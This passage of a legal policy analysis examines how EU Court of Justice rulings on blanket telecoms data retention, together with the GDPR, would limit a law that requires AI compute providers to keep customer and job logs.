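- An owner's details can go once the provider or regulator has decided whether the accounts belong together. A note of the result is enough, and it need not name the owner.
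- User names and login times can go when the provider no longer needs them for security, which may be a matter of weeks or months.

For incidents, the law could add expedited preservation, an order that stops a provider from deleting existing data about a specific matter. In Ireland, Italy, Poland and Spain, such orders normally last 90 days initially. Governments complain that these orders cannot recover data a company has already deleted, which is a real problem when an attack is discovered a year later. The legislature has to decide whether such cases are common enough to justify keeping every engineer's logins for a year, and it does not yet have the evidence to judge. Mildebrath and González Vidal note that there is little quantitative evidence even for telecoms, after some twenty years of debate. A compute law should therefore require the regulator to record how old each log was when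 it proved useful, and provide for a review of the retention periods after two or three years.

### Impact assessments and data protection by design

Article 35 GDPR requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and set out measures to address them. If the risk would remain high despite those measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority before starting the processing.

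The Working Party's 2017 guidelines list nine signs of high risk, and two are usually enough to require an assessment. Logging individual engineers' jobs shows at least three. It is systematic monitoring, it may involve matching separate sets of data, and it affects employees, whom the guidelines count as vulnerable because they cannot easily refuse. It could also cause a customer to lose access to a service, which is another sign. A provider that only added up company totals would probably not need an assessment, though a short note explaining why would help if an authority asked.

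In *Landeshauptstadt Wiesbaden* (2024), C-61/22, a German citizen challenged the EU regulation that requires fingerprints on identity cards. The Court held that Article 35, on impact assessments, did not apply to the adoption of the regulation, because the legislature was not itself processing any data. This is the only judgment since mid-2021 that IPCuria's *All preliminary rulings*, an index of the Court's data protection cases, lists under impact assessments.

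A legislature that wants compute monitoring still has good reason to assess the data protection impact voluntarily, because it will have to defend the law's necessity under the Charter. Under Article 35(10), an assessment made when the law is adopted can also exempt providers from making their own, if the law regulates the specific processing involved. National governments must in any case consult their data protection authority while preparing such a law.

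Article 25 requires the controller to build the principles into its systems. By default, the systems must process only the personal data that each purpose needs, which limits the amount collected, the storage period and the number of people with access. A compute provider could have its scheduling software, which allocates chips to jobs, write usage totals to a separate file without user names. It could then calculate the cut-off from that file and delete login records automatically on a fixed date. The deletion should also cover backups and test copies, since Digi's hacker found a forgotten test copy.

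The obligation falls on the provider, not on the company that wrote the software. Recital 78 only encourages software makers to take data protection into account, so a provider whose scheduler cannot separate totals from names has to change or replace the software.

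## What the Court of Justice has ruled on blanket data retention

Since 2014, the Court of Justice has ruled against laws that make companies keep records about all users without requiring any link between the person and the law's aim. The Court calls this "general and indiscriminate" retention. A short storage period does not make such a law lawful, and the Court has ruled against one that required storage for only a few weeks. The cases below all concern telephone and internet companies.

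Most of the Court's rulings on blanket data retention depend on the ePrivacy Directive. Article 5 makes communications and related traffic data confidential, and bars anyone except the users from storing them without the users' consent. Operators may keep traffic data to deliver a message or send a bill, but must erase them or make them anonymous afterwards. Article 15(1) lets member states make exceptions by law for a closed list of aims, including national security, public security and fighting crime.

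The Court reads that article in the light of the Charter. Besides privacy and data protection, it considers freedom of expression under Article 11, because people who know a company is recording their contacts may communicate less freely. It has given whistleblowers and people bound by professional secrecy as examples.

### The 2006 Data Retention Directive

The first data retention law that the Court struck down was the EU's own Data Retention Directive of 2006. It required member states to make telecoms companies store traffic and location data for between six months and two years, so that the authorities could use the data against serious crime. The duty did not cover the content of calls or messages.

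The campaign group Digital Rights Ireland challenged the data retention rules in Dublin, and more than 11,000 people did so in Austria. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), joined cases C-293/12 and C-594/12, the Court declared the Data Retention Directive invalid. Its press release, *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014), describes the interference with private life and data protection as "wide-ranging and particularly serious".

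Governments won part of the argument. The Court accepted that fighting serious crime was a proper aim and that retained data could help, and it held that the directive left the essence of both rights intact. But the directive went further than was strictly necessary. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2025), in *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks*, identify three faults:

- **No targeting.** Companies had to store everyone's data, without limits by period, place or group of people. The duty covered people with no connection to any crime, and even those whose communications were subject to professional secrecy.
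- **No limits on access.** The directive did not define serious crime, restrict how the authorities used the data, or require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand.
- **No reasoned storage period.** The same range of six to 24 months applied to every kind of data, however useful, and governments had no objective criteria for choosing a period within it.

The Court also criticised the directive for protecting the data weakly against misuse and for not requiring storage in the EU, where an independent authority could supervise it. *Recalibrating Data Retention in the EU*, an analysis in the law journal eucrim, stresses that the Court rejected the directive's design, not data retention as such. Governments could therefore still hope that a better-designed law would survive.

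### National laws after the directive

The judgment did not annul the national laws implementing the directive, but the Swedish operator Tele2 told the authorities the next day that it would stop retaining data. The resulting dispute reached the Court of Justice together with a British case. Swedish law required operators to store all their subscribers' traffic and location data for six months. A British statute let a minister order operators to keep such data for up to 12 months.

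In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), joined cases C-203/15 and C-698/15, the Court held that a member state may not require general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. Article 15(1) of the ePrivacy Directive permits exceptions to confidentiality, but a law that covers every user all the time makes the exception the rule. The Court added that storing people's data without telling them is likely to make them feel under constant surveillance.

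The Court also allowed targeted retention as an alternative. A state may order companies to store traffic and location data in advance for use against serious crime, if it limits the kinds of data, the means of communication, the people concerned and the storage period to what is strictly necessary. Objective evidence must link the chosen people or places to serious crime, at least indirectly.

*Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), C-207/16, concerned much less revealing information. Spanish police investigating the theft of a wallet and a mobile phone wanted to know which SIM cards had been used in the phone over 12 days, and the names and addresses of the cards' owners. An investigating judge refused the request because the theft was not a serious enough crime under Spanish law.

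The case was about access to stored data, and the Court did not rule on the Spanish duty to store the data for 12 months. It held that an interference with fundamental rights requires a serious crime to justify it only if the interference is itself serious. The police could seek the names of the SIM owners for an ordinary offence, because the names would not reveal whom the owners had called or where they had been. The Court based its later rulings on this principle, that the importance of the aim must match the seriousness of the interference.

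### National security and the judgments of 2020

Several governments argued that national security was their own responsibility and outside EU data protection rules. The Court considered this argument in two judgments on 6 October 2020.

*Privacy International*, C-623/17, was about a British law that let ministers order telecoms companies to pass traffic and location data in bulk to the intelligence agencies. The companies did not have to store anything extra, because the agencies kept the data. The Court held that the ePrivacy Directive applies when a state imposes duties on companies, even for national security. According to the Court's press release, *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation requiring* (2020), the ban covers general transmission as well as general retention.

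The other judgment, *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2020, joined cases C-511/18, C-512/18 and C-520/18), is usually called *La Quadrature du Net I*. It concerned French and Belgian laws that required companies to keep all users' traffic and location data for a year. The Court again ruled out general retention as a standing precaution but accepted several narrower measures.

#### A serious threat to the state

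The Court ranks national security above every other aim because it concerns threats, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country. A government may therefore order companies to retain everyone's traffic and location data for a limited period if it has solid grounds to believe it faces a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". Such a threat connects everyone's data to the aim of protecting national security, a connection that is otherwise missing.

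A court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to check that the threat exists and that the government has complied with the safeguards. The government may renew the order if the threat persists, but retention must not become systematic.

This exception has been hard to limit. In their 2026 briefing, Mildebrath and González Vidal report that the French public prosecutor has affirmed a terrorist threat continuously since 1994, and that France's highest courts accept general retention on that basis. Such an order is formally temporary, but a citizen whose data has been stored by companies for years would see little difference between it and a permanent duty.

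#### Identity data and IP addresses

The Court was more lenient about civil identity data, such as a subscriber's name and address, because they disclose nothing about the person's communications. A state may require companies to keep these data for all users to help fight any crime, without setting a specific time limit.

The Court considers IP addresses less sensitive than other traffic data, because the address at the source of a connection does not show whom the user contacted. But someone who combines a user's addresses with records from websites can follow everything that person does online, which makes general retention of addresses a serious interference. The Court still allowed general retention for a limited period to fight serious crime, because an IP address may be the only way to identify someone who shares images of child abuse.

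### Which data for which aim

The table combines the Court's rulings on telecoms companies. Most of it comes from *La Quadrature du Net I*, and the exception for IP addresses in the last column dates from 2024.

| Data | National security | Serious crime and serious threats to public security | Ordinary crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil identity data | From everyone | From everyone | From everyone |
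| IP addresses at the source of a connection | From everyone, for a limited period | From everyone, for a limited period | From everyone, but only under watertight separation |
| Other traffic and location data | From everyone during a serious threat; otherwise by targeting | Only by targeting | No |
| Traffic and location data a company already holds that may shed light on a specific case | Expedited preservation | Expedited preservation | No |

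Each permitted form of retention also requires clear and precise rules and safeguards against abuse. An authority may use retained traffic and location data only for the aim that justified storing them or for a more important one, so police investigating a minor theft can't search a database that a government created to stop terrorists.

A state may target retention at people whom it has identified as a threat on objective evidence, or at areas with a high risk of serious crime. The Court of Justice gives airports, stations and tollbooths as examples of places that a state may cover. A retention order may last only as long as is strictly necessary, but the state can extend it.

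In *La Quadrature du Net I*, the Court also applied the GDPR to hosting companies. It allowed automated analysis of everyone's traffic data only in response to a serious threat to national security.

### Expedited preservation

Expedited preservation, also called a quick freeze, is an order not to delete existing data. For example, an operator might normally delete its connection records after a month. If police learn that somebody used the network in a kidnapping three weeks earlier, they can still have the relevant records preserved.

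The idea is older than the Court's case law. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime already requires its parties to make such orders possible. In *La Quadrature du Net I*, the Court set the conditions under EU law:

- A serious crime or an attack on national security must have happened, or the authorities must reasonably suspect one.
- The competent authority must issue a decision that a court can effectively review.
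- The order may cover only data that could shed light on the case, for a fixed period that the authority can extend if necessary.
- The law must state the purposes of preservation, because they differ from the purpose for which the company first stored the data.

The order can extend beyond suspects to the victim, people in the victim's social or professional circle, or everyone whose phone was near the scene, provided objective factors suggest that their data could help.

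National rules on freezing data vary widely. Slovenia allows a freeze of 30 days, which the authorities can extend once to 60, while Portugal allows three months at first and a year in total. Austria has no general retention duty but lets its authorities freeze specified data for 12 months. Germany had no dedicated procedure for freezing data by July 2026, though its government had proposed allowing freezes of certain data for up to three months.

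Campaigners prefer expedited preservation to blanket retention because it affects few people and follows a specific event. EDRi thinks expedited preservation provides enough evidence when combined with the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which since August 2026 has let authorities order companies in other member states to preserve or produce data. Law-enforcement experts advising the Commission reply that such an order works only if the company has already stored the data.

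Under the French version of the quick freeze, as Mildebrath and González Vidal describe it, the police can apparently freeze data that companies hold only because of a national security order, and then use them in an ordinary investigation of serious crime. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that data stored for a more important aim are unavailable for a less important one, because the original limits on the data still apply when a freeze order extends their storage.

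### The Irish and German cases of 2022

Governments kept looking for ways around the ban. *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022), C-140/20, arose from the murder conviction of Graham Dwyer, an Irish architect who was serving a life sentence. The prosecution had relied partly on mobile phone records at his trial. Irish law had required operators to keep telephone data for two years and internet data for one.

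The Court refused to treat particularly serious crime like a threat to national security. Crime is a constant feature of society, while the 2020 exception requires a specific, genuine threat to the state that is present or foreseeable. The Court also told the Irish judges that they could not postpone the effects of its ruling to protect existing cases. Irish law would determine whether the prosecution could still use the records as evidence, subject to EU principles of fairness and effectiveness. The Irish courts later upheld Dwyer's conviction.

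The judgment also addresses a requirement close to a know-your-customer duty. The Court said that EU law does not prevent a state from requiring shops to check and record the identity of people who buy prepaid SIM cards, and to give the authorities access where necessary. Such a register contains civil identity data about every buyer but no information about their calls.

*SpaceNet* (2022), joined cases C-793/19 and C-794/19, concerned a more restrained German law that required operators to keep traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four. The law left out e-mail data and the websites people visited, and it set strict rules on security and access.

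The Court still found the law incompatible with EU law. The remaining data covered nearly the whole population, and the Court considered that even a few weeks of data could reveal a person's habits, movements and social contacts. Good access rules could not make the law compatible, because storing the data is a separate interference, whether or not anyone looks at them later.

#### How governments have responded

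The rulings left targeted retention as the main way for governments to store traffic data to fight serious crime, but few have made it work. Many of the laws they call targeted limit only the kinds of data or the storage period. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that Eurojust (the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors) and a network of cybercrime prosecutors concluded that such general limits don't count as targeting.

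Belgium and Denmark passed laws that target data retention at selected areas or people. EDRi calls this general retention "in disguise". *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention* (Berthélémy and Lund, 2026) argues that the Belgian government's geographical criteria cover almost the entire country.

Governments object that nobody knows in advance where a crime will happen or who will commit it. In a 2025 survey, member states also warned of technical difficulties and constitutional problems, and proposed instead to vary which kinds of data are stored and for how long, with strict rules on access. The Meijers Committee, a group of experts on European law, replied that safeguards on access can't make up for missing safeguards on storage, a view that *SpaceNet* supports.

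The Court's judges knew that limiting data retention would cause practical problems for police, but they gave more weight to the harm of keeping records on everyone. A French Senate report from 2023 pointed out that about 20 member states had explained these problems to the Court in its main retention cases.

Better evidence might change that balance. A study published in 2026 compared 11 member states from 2000 to 2019 and found that overall crime fell after they introduced data retention, though only after at least a year. The decline seemed to come from deterrence rather than more arrests. This weakens the study's support for retention, because a measure that deters criminals by making people feel watched may also deter whistleblowers, which the Court counts as a harm.

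### The 2024 ruling on IP addresses

The next case concerned film and music piracy. The French agency Hadopi, since merged into the media regulator Arcom, tried to stop people from sharing copyrighted works online. Rights holders collected the IP addresses of suspected file-sharers and sent them to the agency, which asked internet companies for the subscribers' names. A subscriber received two warnings and risked prosecution after a third incident.

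The system depended on a French duty to keep every customer's IP addresses for a year. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) puts the number of automated requests to internet companies at several million a year. Under the 2020 judgment the system seemed unlawful, because only serious crime could justify general retention of IP addresses, and illegal file-sharing was a minor offence.

In *La Quadrature du Net II* (2024), C-470/21, the full Court, which sits only in exceptionally important cases, held that general retention of IP addresses is not a serious interference if the method of storage rules out precise conclusions about a person's private life. A state may then require such retention to fight ordinary crime.

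#### Watertight separation

The Court's main condition is a "genuinely watertight separation" of the different kinds of retained data. A national law has to ensure the following:

- Companies store civil identity data, IP addresses, other traffic data and location data separately from one another.
- A secure and reliable computer system prevents anyone from combining them throughout the storage period.
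- The system may link an IP address to a name only in order to identify a subscriber, through a technical process that leaves the separation intact.
- A public authority other than the one that wants the data regularly checks that the system works.

EDRi compares the result to a "black box". An official can enter an IP address and a time to get the name of the subscriber who had that address then, but can't enter a name to get a history of that person's connections.

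The storage method is only part of the safeguard, because the authority may already know something revealing about the user. If it knows that an IP address visited a forum for people with a certain illness, learning the subscriber's name links that person to the illness. The Court thought this would be unusual for Hadopi, which mostly knew the titles of films and songs. It also relied on rules limiting which officials could see the data and what they could do with them.

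#### A turn or a narrow exception

In their 2026 briefing, Mildebrath and González Vidal report that commentators disagree about how much the judgment changed. Some read it as a change of doctrine, some as a refinement of the earlier cases, and others as a decision tied to its particular facts.

Those who see a change of doctrine can point out that in 2020 the Court required a serious crime to justify general retention of IP addresses, but in 2024 it allowed retention for sending warning letters about pirated films. The Court also seemed impressed by the argument, which governments had been making for years, that offences committed online would go unpunished without retention. The Bavarian interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, welcomes the 2024 ruling and considers a general duty to store IP addresses compatible with EU law.

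Others read the ruling narrowly because its conditions fit Hadopi so closely. In most investigations, the police want a name because they know what the user did online, and EDRi notes that the Court treated the final stage of the French procedure as potentially serious for a similar reason. EDRi also doubts that internet companies currently store data in the way the Court requires. It fears that governments will cite the ruling as permission and ignore the separation it requires.

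Some academics think the Court was wrong even about IP addresses. Maurer and Tuchtfeld argue that it gave too little weight to less intrusive alternatives. Rojszczak believes the Court underestimated how easily authorities can combine data from different sources.

The European Data Protection Board accepts the ruling for IP addresses, but said in November 2024 that the same reasoning cannot justify general retention of more revealing traffic and location data.

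The narrow reading, which limits the ruling to IP addresses, fits the facts of the case better, but the Court's reasoning is harder to limit in that way. If the seriousness of retention depends on what someone could learn from the data as stored, there is no obvious reason to apply that test only to IP addresses. The best reason for doing so is necessity, since an IP address may be the only lead to an unknown person online, and a month of location records rarely is.

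### Advocate General Szpunar's opinion of September 2026

The Court may soon have to choose between these readings. In *Académie Fiscale and Others*, C-661/24, the Belgian Constitutional Court has asked it about Belgium's data retention law of July 2022, the country's third after judges annulled the first two. The disputed provisions cover traffic and location data that operators store to combat fraud, malicious use of their networks and security breaches. MLex (2026) gives the storage period as 12 months.

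The provisions on targeting by area are not part of the case, because the Belgian court had already upheld them. The Court of Justice will therefore not decide whether a map that covers almost the whole country still counts as targeted.

Maciej Szpunar, the advocate general who had also advised the Court in the Hadopi case, delivered his opinion on 3 September 2026. An advocate general proposes a solution to the judges, who are free to reject it. According to the Court's press release, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), Szpunar would extend the 2024 reasoning from IP addresses to all traffic and location data. A state could then require general retention for any of the aims in the ePrivacy Directive, which include fighting ordinary crime, if three conditions were met:

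- The different kinds of data remain separate throughout the storage period, so that nobody can use them together.
- The stored data do not permit precise conclusions about users' private lives.
- The retention does not go beyond what is strictly necessary.

His argument is partly practical, because one well-separated store of data could be safer than three poorly separated ones. Under the current rules, a company may have to keep one set of data for national security, another for serious crime and a third for ordinary offences. Berthélémy and Lund report his concern that these overlapping copies increase the risk of leaks and misuse, especially where a national security order has become permanent in practice, as in France and Denmark.

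#### What separation can and cannot hide

Berthélémy and Lund object that Szpunar solves an administrative problem by lowering the level of protection. The Court has consistently treated storage as an interference even if nobody uses the data, and has rejected the governments' claim that strict access rules make general retention acceptable.

Szpunar partly answers this. Separation limits what anyone can learn from a database, including a hacker or a dishonest employee, whereas an access rule governs what officials may do with it. A legislature that merely promised to restrict access would not meet his conditions.

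But separating different kinds of data is much less effective when one kind is revealing by itself. A list of IP addresses without names reveals little about anyone, but a year of one phone's movements usually shows where its owner sleeps and works, and perhaps which clinic or church they visit, so it can identify them without a subscriber's name. Storing the location history separately from the call records would not hide any of this. The operator would also have to break up the location history, for example by changing the phone's code every day, which would make the data much less useful to investigators.

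Szpunar's second condition could rule out much of the retention that his first seems to permit, so governments may gain less from his opinion than its supporters and critics suggest.

#### Why the Belgian law would still fail

Even on this more permissive approach, Szpunar considers the disputed Belgian rules unlawful. They let operators store a very broad range of traffic and location data without requiring them to separate it. They also let operators decide, in some circumstances, which data they need and whether to extend the storage period. In his view, the rules are not clear and precise enough and lack sufficient safeguards.

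Other countries may have the same problem. *AG Opinion flags new data retention compliance risks for Irish telecoms*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, points out that Ireland's 2022 statute requires security measures and restricts access but does not expressly require operators to separate different kinds of data. If the Court follows Szpunar, a general duty to keep data secure will probably not be enough.

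According to the *Official Journal of the European Union* (2025), the Belgian judges also asked whether they could temporarily keep an unlawful statute in force so that the authorities could go on using data already collected. Szpunar answers no, because only the Court of Justice can limit the temporal effects of its rulings, and only in exceptional cases. A government that relies on a doubtful retention law therefore cannot count on a transition period if the law is found unlawful.

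The Court heard the case on 14 April 2026 and does not appear to have ruled by early December. It decided the Hadopi case seven months after Szpunar's second opinion, so a similar pace would mean a ruling in spring 2027. Until then, the general retention of traffic and location data to fight crime remains unlawful, and the 2024 exception covers only IP addresses.

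## Whether the retention rulings reach compute logs

Most of the rulings on blanket retention interpret the ePrivacy Directive, which deals mainly with telephone and internet companies. A company that rents out AI chips is probably outside most of that directive, but the limits in those rulings may still apply to it, because in *La Quadrature du Net I* the Court of Justice applied the same limits to hosting companies under the GDPR. No court has decided whether compute providers are in the same position as hosting companies, so what follows is inference.

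### The ruling on hosting companies

French law required hosting companies, which store content for their customers, to keep data that could identify anyone who helped create that content. A 2011 decree required them to keep, for one year, connection identifiers, the time and nature of each operation and, if the company collected them, names, e-mail addresses and payment details. This data resembles a cloud company's account log.

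The Court found that the ePrivacy Directive governs internet access, which is a communications service, while the GDPR governs hosting services that do not consist wholly or mainly in carrying signals. Article 23 GDPR lets a law restrict data protection rights for certain public aims if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The Court held that this article, read in the light of the Charter, does not allow a member state to make hosting companies retain, generally and indiscriminately, personal data relating to their services.

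The Court reasoned in only a few paragraphs that its findings on telecoms companies applied to Article 23 *mutatis mutandis*, meaning with the necessary changes. The ban and its exceptions should therefore both apply, so a state could still require a hosting company to keep basic identity data about all its users. The Court did not explain what the necessary changes might be, and most of the argument about compute logs depends on them.

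An ordinary AI cloud service appears to count as hosting, which EU law defines as storing information that a customer provides, at the customer's request. Recital 29 of the Digital Services Act gives cloud computing as an example. A customer who rents a cluster stores training data, code and model files on the provider's machines. The definition fits less well if a company only leases floor space and electricity for the customer's own servers.

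In ruling on the French law, the Court did not limit its answer to hosts of published content, and it relied on privacy and data protection as well as freedom of expression. This weakens the fair distinction a government could draw between people who publish online, whose freedom of expression was at stake under the French law, and compute customers, most of whom publish nothing from the cluster.

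The ruling also concerned a national law. An EU regulation on compute would have the same rank as the GDPR, so Article 23 would not bind the EU legislature in the same way. This would give the legislature little extra freedom, because the Court struck down the EU's own Data Retention Directive by applying the Charter directly.

### Why chip rental is probably not a communications service

The ePrivacy Directive takes its definition of an "electronic communications service" from the European Electronic Communications Code of 2018. The definition covers internet access, services that let people communicate with each other, and services that consist wholly or mainly in carrying signals. Chips in a training cluster exchange many signals, but the customer pays for the computation.

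*Google* (2019), C-193/18, supports this reading. Germany's telecoms regulator wanted Google to register Gmail as a communications service. The Court held that Gmail did not meet the definition then in force, even though it sends messages over the internet, because it was mainly internet access companies and network operators that carried the signals. The 2018 Code now covers e-mail as a service for communication between people, but renting out chips doesn't fit that category.

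The directive is also largely confined to publicly available services on public networks, and the cables between servers in a data centre are not a public network. If a cloud company sells internet access or a messaging tool alongside computing power, the directive covers the internet access or messaging tool. Article 5(3) applies more widely, and generally requires any company to get consent before reading information from a user's device. It could apply if a provider installed monitoring software on engineers' laptops, but it probably doesn't cover readings from the provider's own servers.

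A compute provider outside the ePrivacy Directive has no special duty to erase traffic data, so the GDPR's general limit on storage determines how long it may keep its logs.

Second, Article 23 GDPR gives the legislature more aims to choose from. The ePrivacy Directive permits exceptions only for a closed list of aims, such as national security and fighting crime. Article 23 adds "other important objectives of general public interest" and the work of regulators. Checking whether a developer has notified the Commission of a large model fits Article 23 much better than the Directive, because failing to notify is a regulatory breach under the AI Act, for which the Commission can impose a fine.

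The Court requires more important aims for more intrusive retention, and it is unclear where such an aim would rank. A drafter should probably assume that it ranks below serious crime. It could then justify keeping records that reveal little about people, but not retention that seriously interferes with their private lives.

### What job logs reveal about people

A law that made providers keep job logs for every user would affect users under no suspicion, such as a student training a small speech model, a hospital or a start-up with a chatbot. The Court found the same fault in the Data Retention Directive.

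Job logs can be surprisingly personal. In a year of records for one researcher at a biotechnology company, the names of her jobs and files may show that she moved from vaccines to toxins in March. The start times show when she worked and when she was away, the shared project folders show who her colleagues are, and the login addresses suggest where she was.

The Court treats an interference as serious when the data, taken as a whole, allow very precise conclusions about someone's private life. The Council of the EU's *Future rules on data retention in the European Union* (2025), the Danish presidency's summary of the case law for member states, lists the Court's examples: everyday habits, places of residence, movements, activities, and social relationships and surroundings. The researcher's job log covers several of these. Arguing that the log is about her work would not help the government,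 because the Court held in *Volker und Markus Schecke* that data can concern private life even if they relate to professional activities.

Logging could also discourage legitimate research. A researcher who tests whether a model can help design a pathogen, so that such misuse can be prevented, may run jobs that look much like those of someone trying to design one. If she expects an official to read the job names, she may choose a topic less likely to raise suspicion. In the telecoms rulings, the Court considered freedom of expression, but a university may have a better argument under Article 13 of the Charter, which protects scientific research and academic freedom. The Court interpreted academic freedom broadly, to include the freedom to conduct research, in *Commission v Hungary* (2020), C-66/18. That case concerned the law that led Central European University to move from Budapest to Vienna.

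Nobody appears to have measured whether compute logs discourage research. The Court did not ask for measurements in the telecoms cases either.

### Why compute customers differ from telephone users

A government defending a compute law would first point out that large compute customers are mostly companies. Almost everybody has a telephone, by contrast, and the Court objected in *SpaceNet* that even the reduced German duty covered nearly the whole population. The ruling on hosting also concerns only personal data, so it does not stop a state from requiring providers to keep records of a company's monthly chip-hours.

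The law would affect few people if it covered only customers above a usage cut-off. A provider with 10,000 H100 chips can have at most 12 customers that each use at least 7 million chip-hours a year. If each of them gave 50 engineers access, the law would affect about 600 people. It would affect far more if it covered every account, because cloud companies also serve many small customers.

A cut-off in chip-hours might even count as targeting. The Court has mostly discussed targeting by person or place, but according to the Council's paper it also accepts other objective, non-discriminatory criteria if they connect the data to the law's aim. Chip-hours seem to meet this test, because only customers above the cut-off can carry out the training runs the law is about. Those customers need not be suspected of anything, but the Court already allows targeted retention at airports, where it covers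 travellers who are not suspected either.

Machine readings also reveal little about private life. A cluster's power draw, for example, doesn't show where anyone spent the night. The Court allows states to keep civil identity data about everyone and to make shops register buyers of prepaid SIM cards, so a duty to record who opened a compute account should be acceptable too.

That last argument has limits, because the banking model of KYC collects birth dates, nationalities and shareholdings as well as civil identity data. A person's stake in a company reveals something about their wealth. The Court gave weight to this in *WM and Sovim*, although it objected mainly to publication.

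Governments can also cite *La Quadrature du Net II*, where the Court gave weight to the risk that whole categories of online offence would go unpunished. This argument is stronger for a break-in, where the login records may be the only lead, than for training runs, because company totals already reveal most of the large ones.

The table shows how the rulings would probably apply if a law required providers to keep each kind of record for all their customers.

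| Record | Closest telecoms record | Could a law require it for everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Company name and monthly chip-hours | None | Yes; the retention rulings do not apply unless the customer is a sole trader |
| Name and contact details of the account holder | Civil identity data | Probably |
| Owners' birth dates, home addresses and shares | Partly civil identity data | Doubtful |
| Login addresses stored with user names | IP addresses without watertight separation | Only against serious crime or threats to security, for a limited period |
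| Job records for each user | Traffic data | Probably only during a serious threat to national security |

The lenient arguments are convincing for the first two rows and much weaker for the last two. Access logs fit the 2024 exception for IP addresses particularly poorly, because the exception requires the addresses to be stored separately and an access log normally puts the address, the user name and the time on the same line.

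The Court may soon relax its approach. If it follows Advocate General Szpunar's opinion on watertight separation and extends the idea to hosting, a state could perhaps require general retention of job records in a form that hides what each person does. A provider could store each job's chip-hours separately from the user names, with no way to connect them. But investigators usually want job records so they can connect a job with a person.

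### The airline passenger case

The Court has at least once upheld the collection of data from everyone, in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), C-817/19. A Belgian human rights group had challenged the Belgian law implementing the Passenger Name Record Directive of 2016. Under the directive, airlines send a national unit the booking data of every passenger entering or leaving the EU, including names, payment details, travelling companions and luggage. The unit compares the data with police databases and with risk criteria set in advance, to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

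The Court upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly:

- Airlines may send only the kinds of data that the directive clearly lists.
- The authorities may use the system only against terrorism, and against serious crime that has at least an indirect link to air travel.
- A state may include all flights within the EU only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise it must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports.
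- The unit may keep every passenger's data for six months. After that, it may keep only the data of passengers for whom there is objective evidence of a risk.

The directive provided for everyone's data to be stored for five years, with names masked after six months. The Court did not accept masking as a substitute for deletion.

In 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people the system's automated checks flagged proved to be wrong matches when an official reviewed them. The Court considered this number fairly substantial but did not reject the system over it, partly because the directive requires a person to review each match before anyone acts on it.

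Three months later, in *SpaceNet*, the Court rejected a German law that stored telephone and internet data for only ten weeks, so the length of storage cannot explain the difference. A booking describes one journey, while telephone records cover a person's daily life. Passengers also cross a border, where states have long carried out checks. In its 2017 opinion on the agreement with Canada, the Court also reasoned that exempting some passengers would make the checks easy to evade and defeat their purpose of finding unknown suspects among all passengers.

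Compute monitoring resembles the airline system in some ways. It covers a specific commercial activity that people can avoid more easily than the telephone, and the regulator is looking for someone it cannot name in advance. A legislature could use the judgment to defend keeping account details for every large customer for six months, and after that only for customers who show signs of an undeclared training run. The data would be more closely connected to the aim than flight data is, because training a very large model requires a great many chips.

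The comparison with the airline system is less useful for job logs. Like telephone records, job logs record someone's working life day after day, and there is no border crossing to justify a check. An airline system can't exempt passengers without defeating its purpose, but a compute regulator can exempt small customers, and the Court would surely ask why it had not done so.

Six months is also too short for longer training runs, because their first records would expire before the runs ended. The legislature can avoid most of this problem by relying on company totals. Neither the retention rulings nor the airline case limits how long providers can keep those totals, unless the totals identify a person.

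### Catastrophic AI risk as a threat to national security

A government that wanted to log every user's jobs would have its best chance if it relied on national security, because only that aim can justify general retention of revealing traffic data. The logging order would have to meet the Court's definition of national security, its test for the threat and its time limit.

#### The definition and the threat

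In *La Quadrature du Net I* the Court described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. This covers preventing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, particularly by directly threatening the population or the state.

Some catastrophic AI risks fit this definition easily. A group that uses a model to design a pathogen is engaged in terrorism. Losing control of a powerful model is a less obvious case, because the developer may intend no harm. But the definition depends on what an activity is capable of causing, so training such a model could arguably qualify if it endangered the whole population.

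Proving the threat is harder, because it must be genuine and either present or foreseeable. In *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* the Court added that sufficiently concrete circumstances must have arisen. A forecast that some future model could kill millions of people, even one that many experts share, describes a general risk without identifying who is about to do what.

The word "foreseeable" means that a government can act before an attack. Suppose a developer's tests show that a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and somebody then steals it. If the intelligence services believe the thieves are renting chips in Europe, the government can point to a specific model and a plausible way the thieves could use it. A court would probably accept that as a concrete threat.

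Governments could also argue that they have a duty to act. Mildebrath and González Vidal note that the Charter can oblige states to protect people's lives and physical integrity, and that one academic thinks abandoning data retention altogether could breach this duty. Others reply that legislatures have wide discretion and that little evidence shows retention works. Even if the duty exists, it has to be balanced against privacy, and it does not specifically require job logs.

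#### The time limit and the need for everyone's data

A general retention order has to be temporary, but compute monitoring, as its supporters describe it, is permanent oversight of an industry. The risk that monitoring addresses will last as long as people train powerful models, and may grow.

A government could renew the order repeatedly, as France has done on terrorism grounds. Mildebrath and González Vidal quote the scholar L. M. Landerer, who says France is "creatively exploiting" the exception, and report continuing disagreement about whether its approach complies with EU law. A legislature planning a scheme to last decades would be relying on repeated renewal, the weakest point in the case law.

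The order must also be strictly necessary, even during a real threat. If the danger comes from training a very large model, the government can find the few customers with enough chips and doesn't need anyone else's logs. The argument for logging everybody is stronger when the danger comes from adapting an existing model, because a small customer could do that with far less computing power. But such a job would look like thousands of others, so the logs would mostly help investigators after they had a suspect.

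If the ban on reusing retained data for a less important aim also applies to job logs, a regulator could not search logs stored to counter a terrorist threat for developers that had failed to notify the Commission. It would need a separate legal basis and, in practice, a separate set of records.

#### Staying outside EU law

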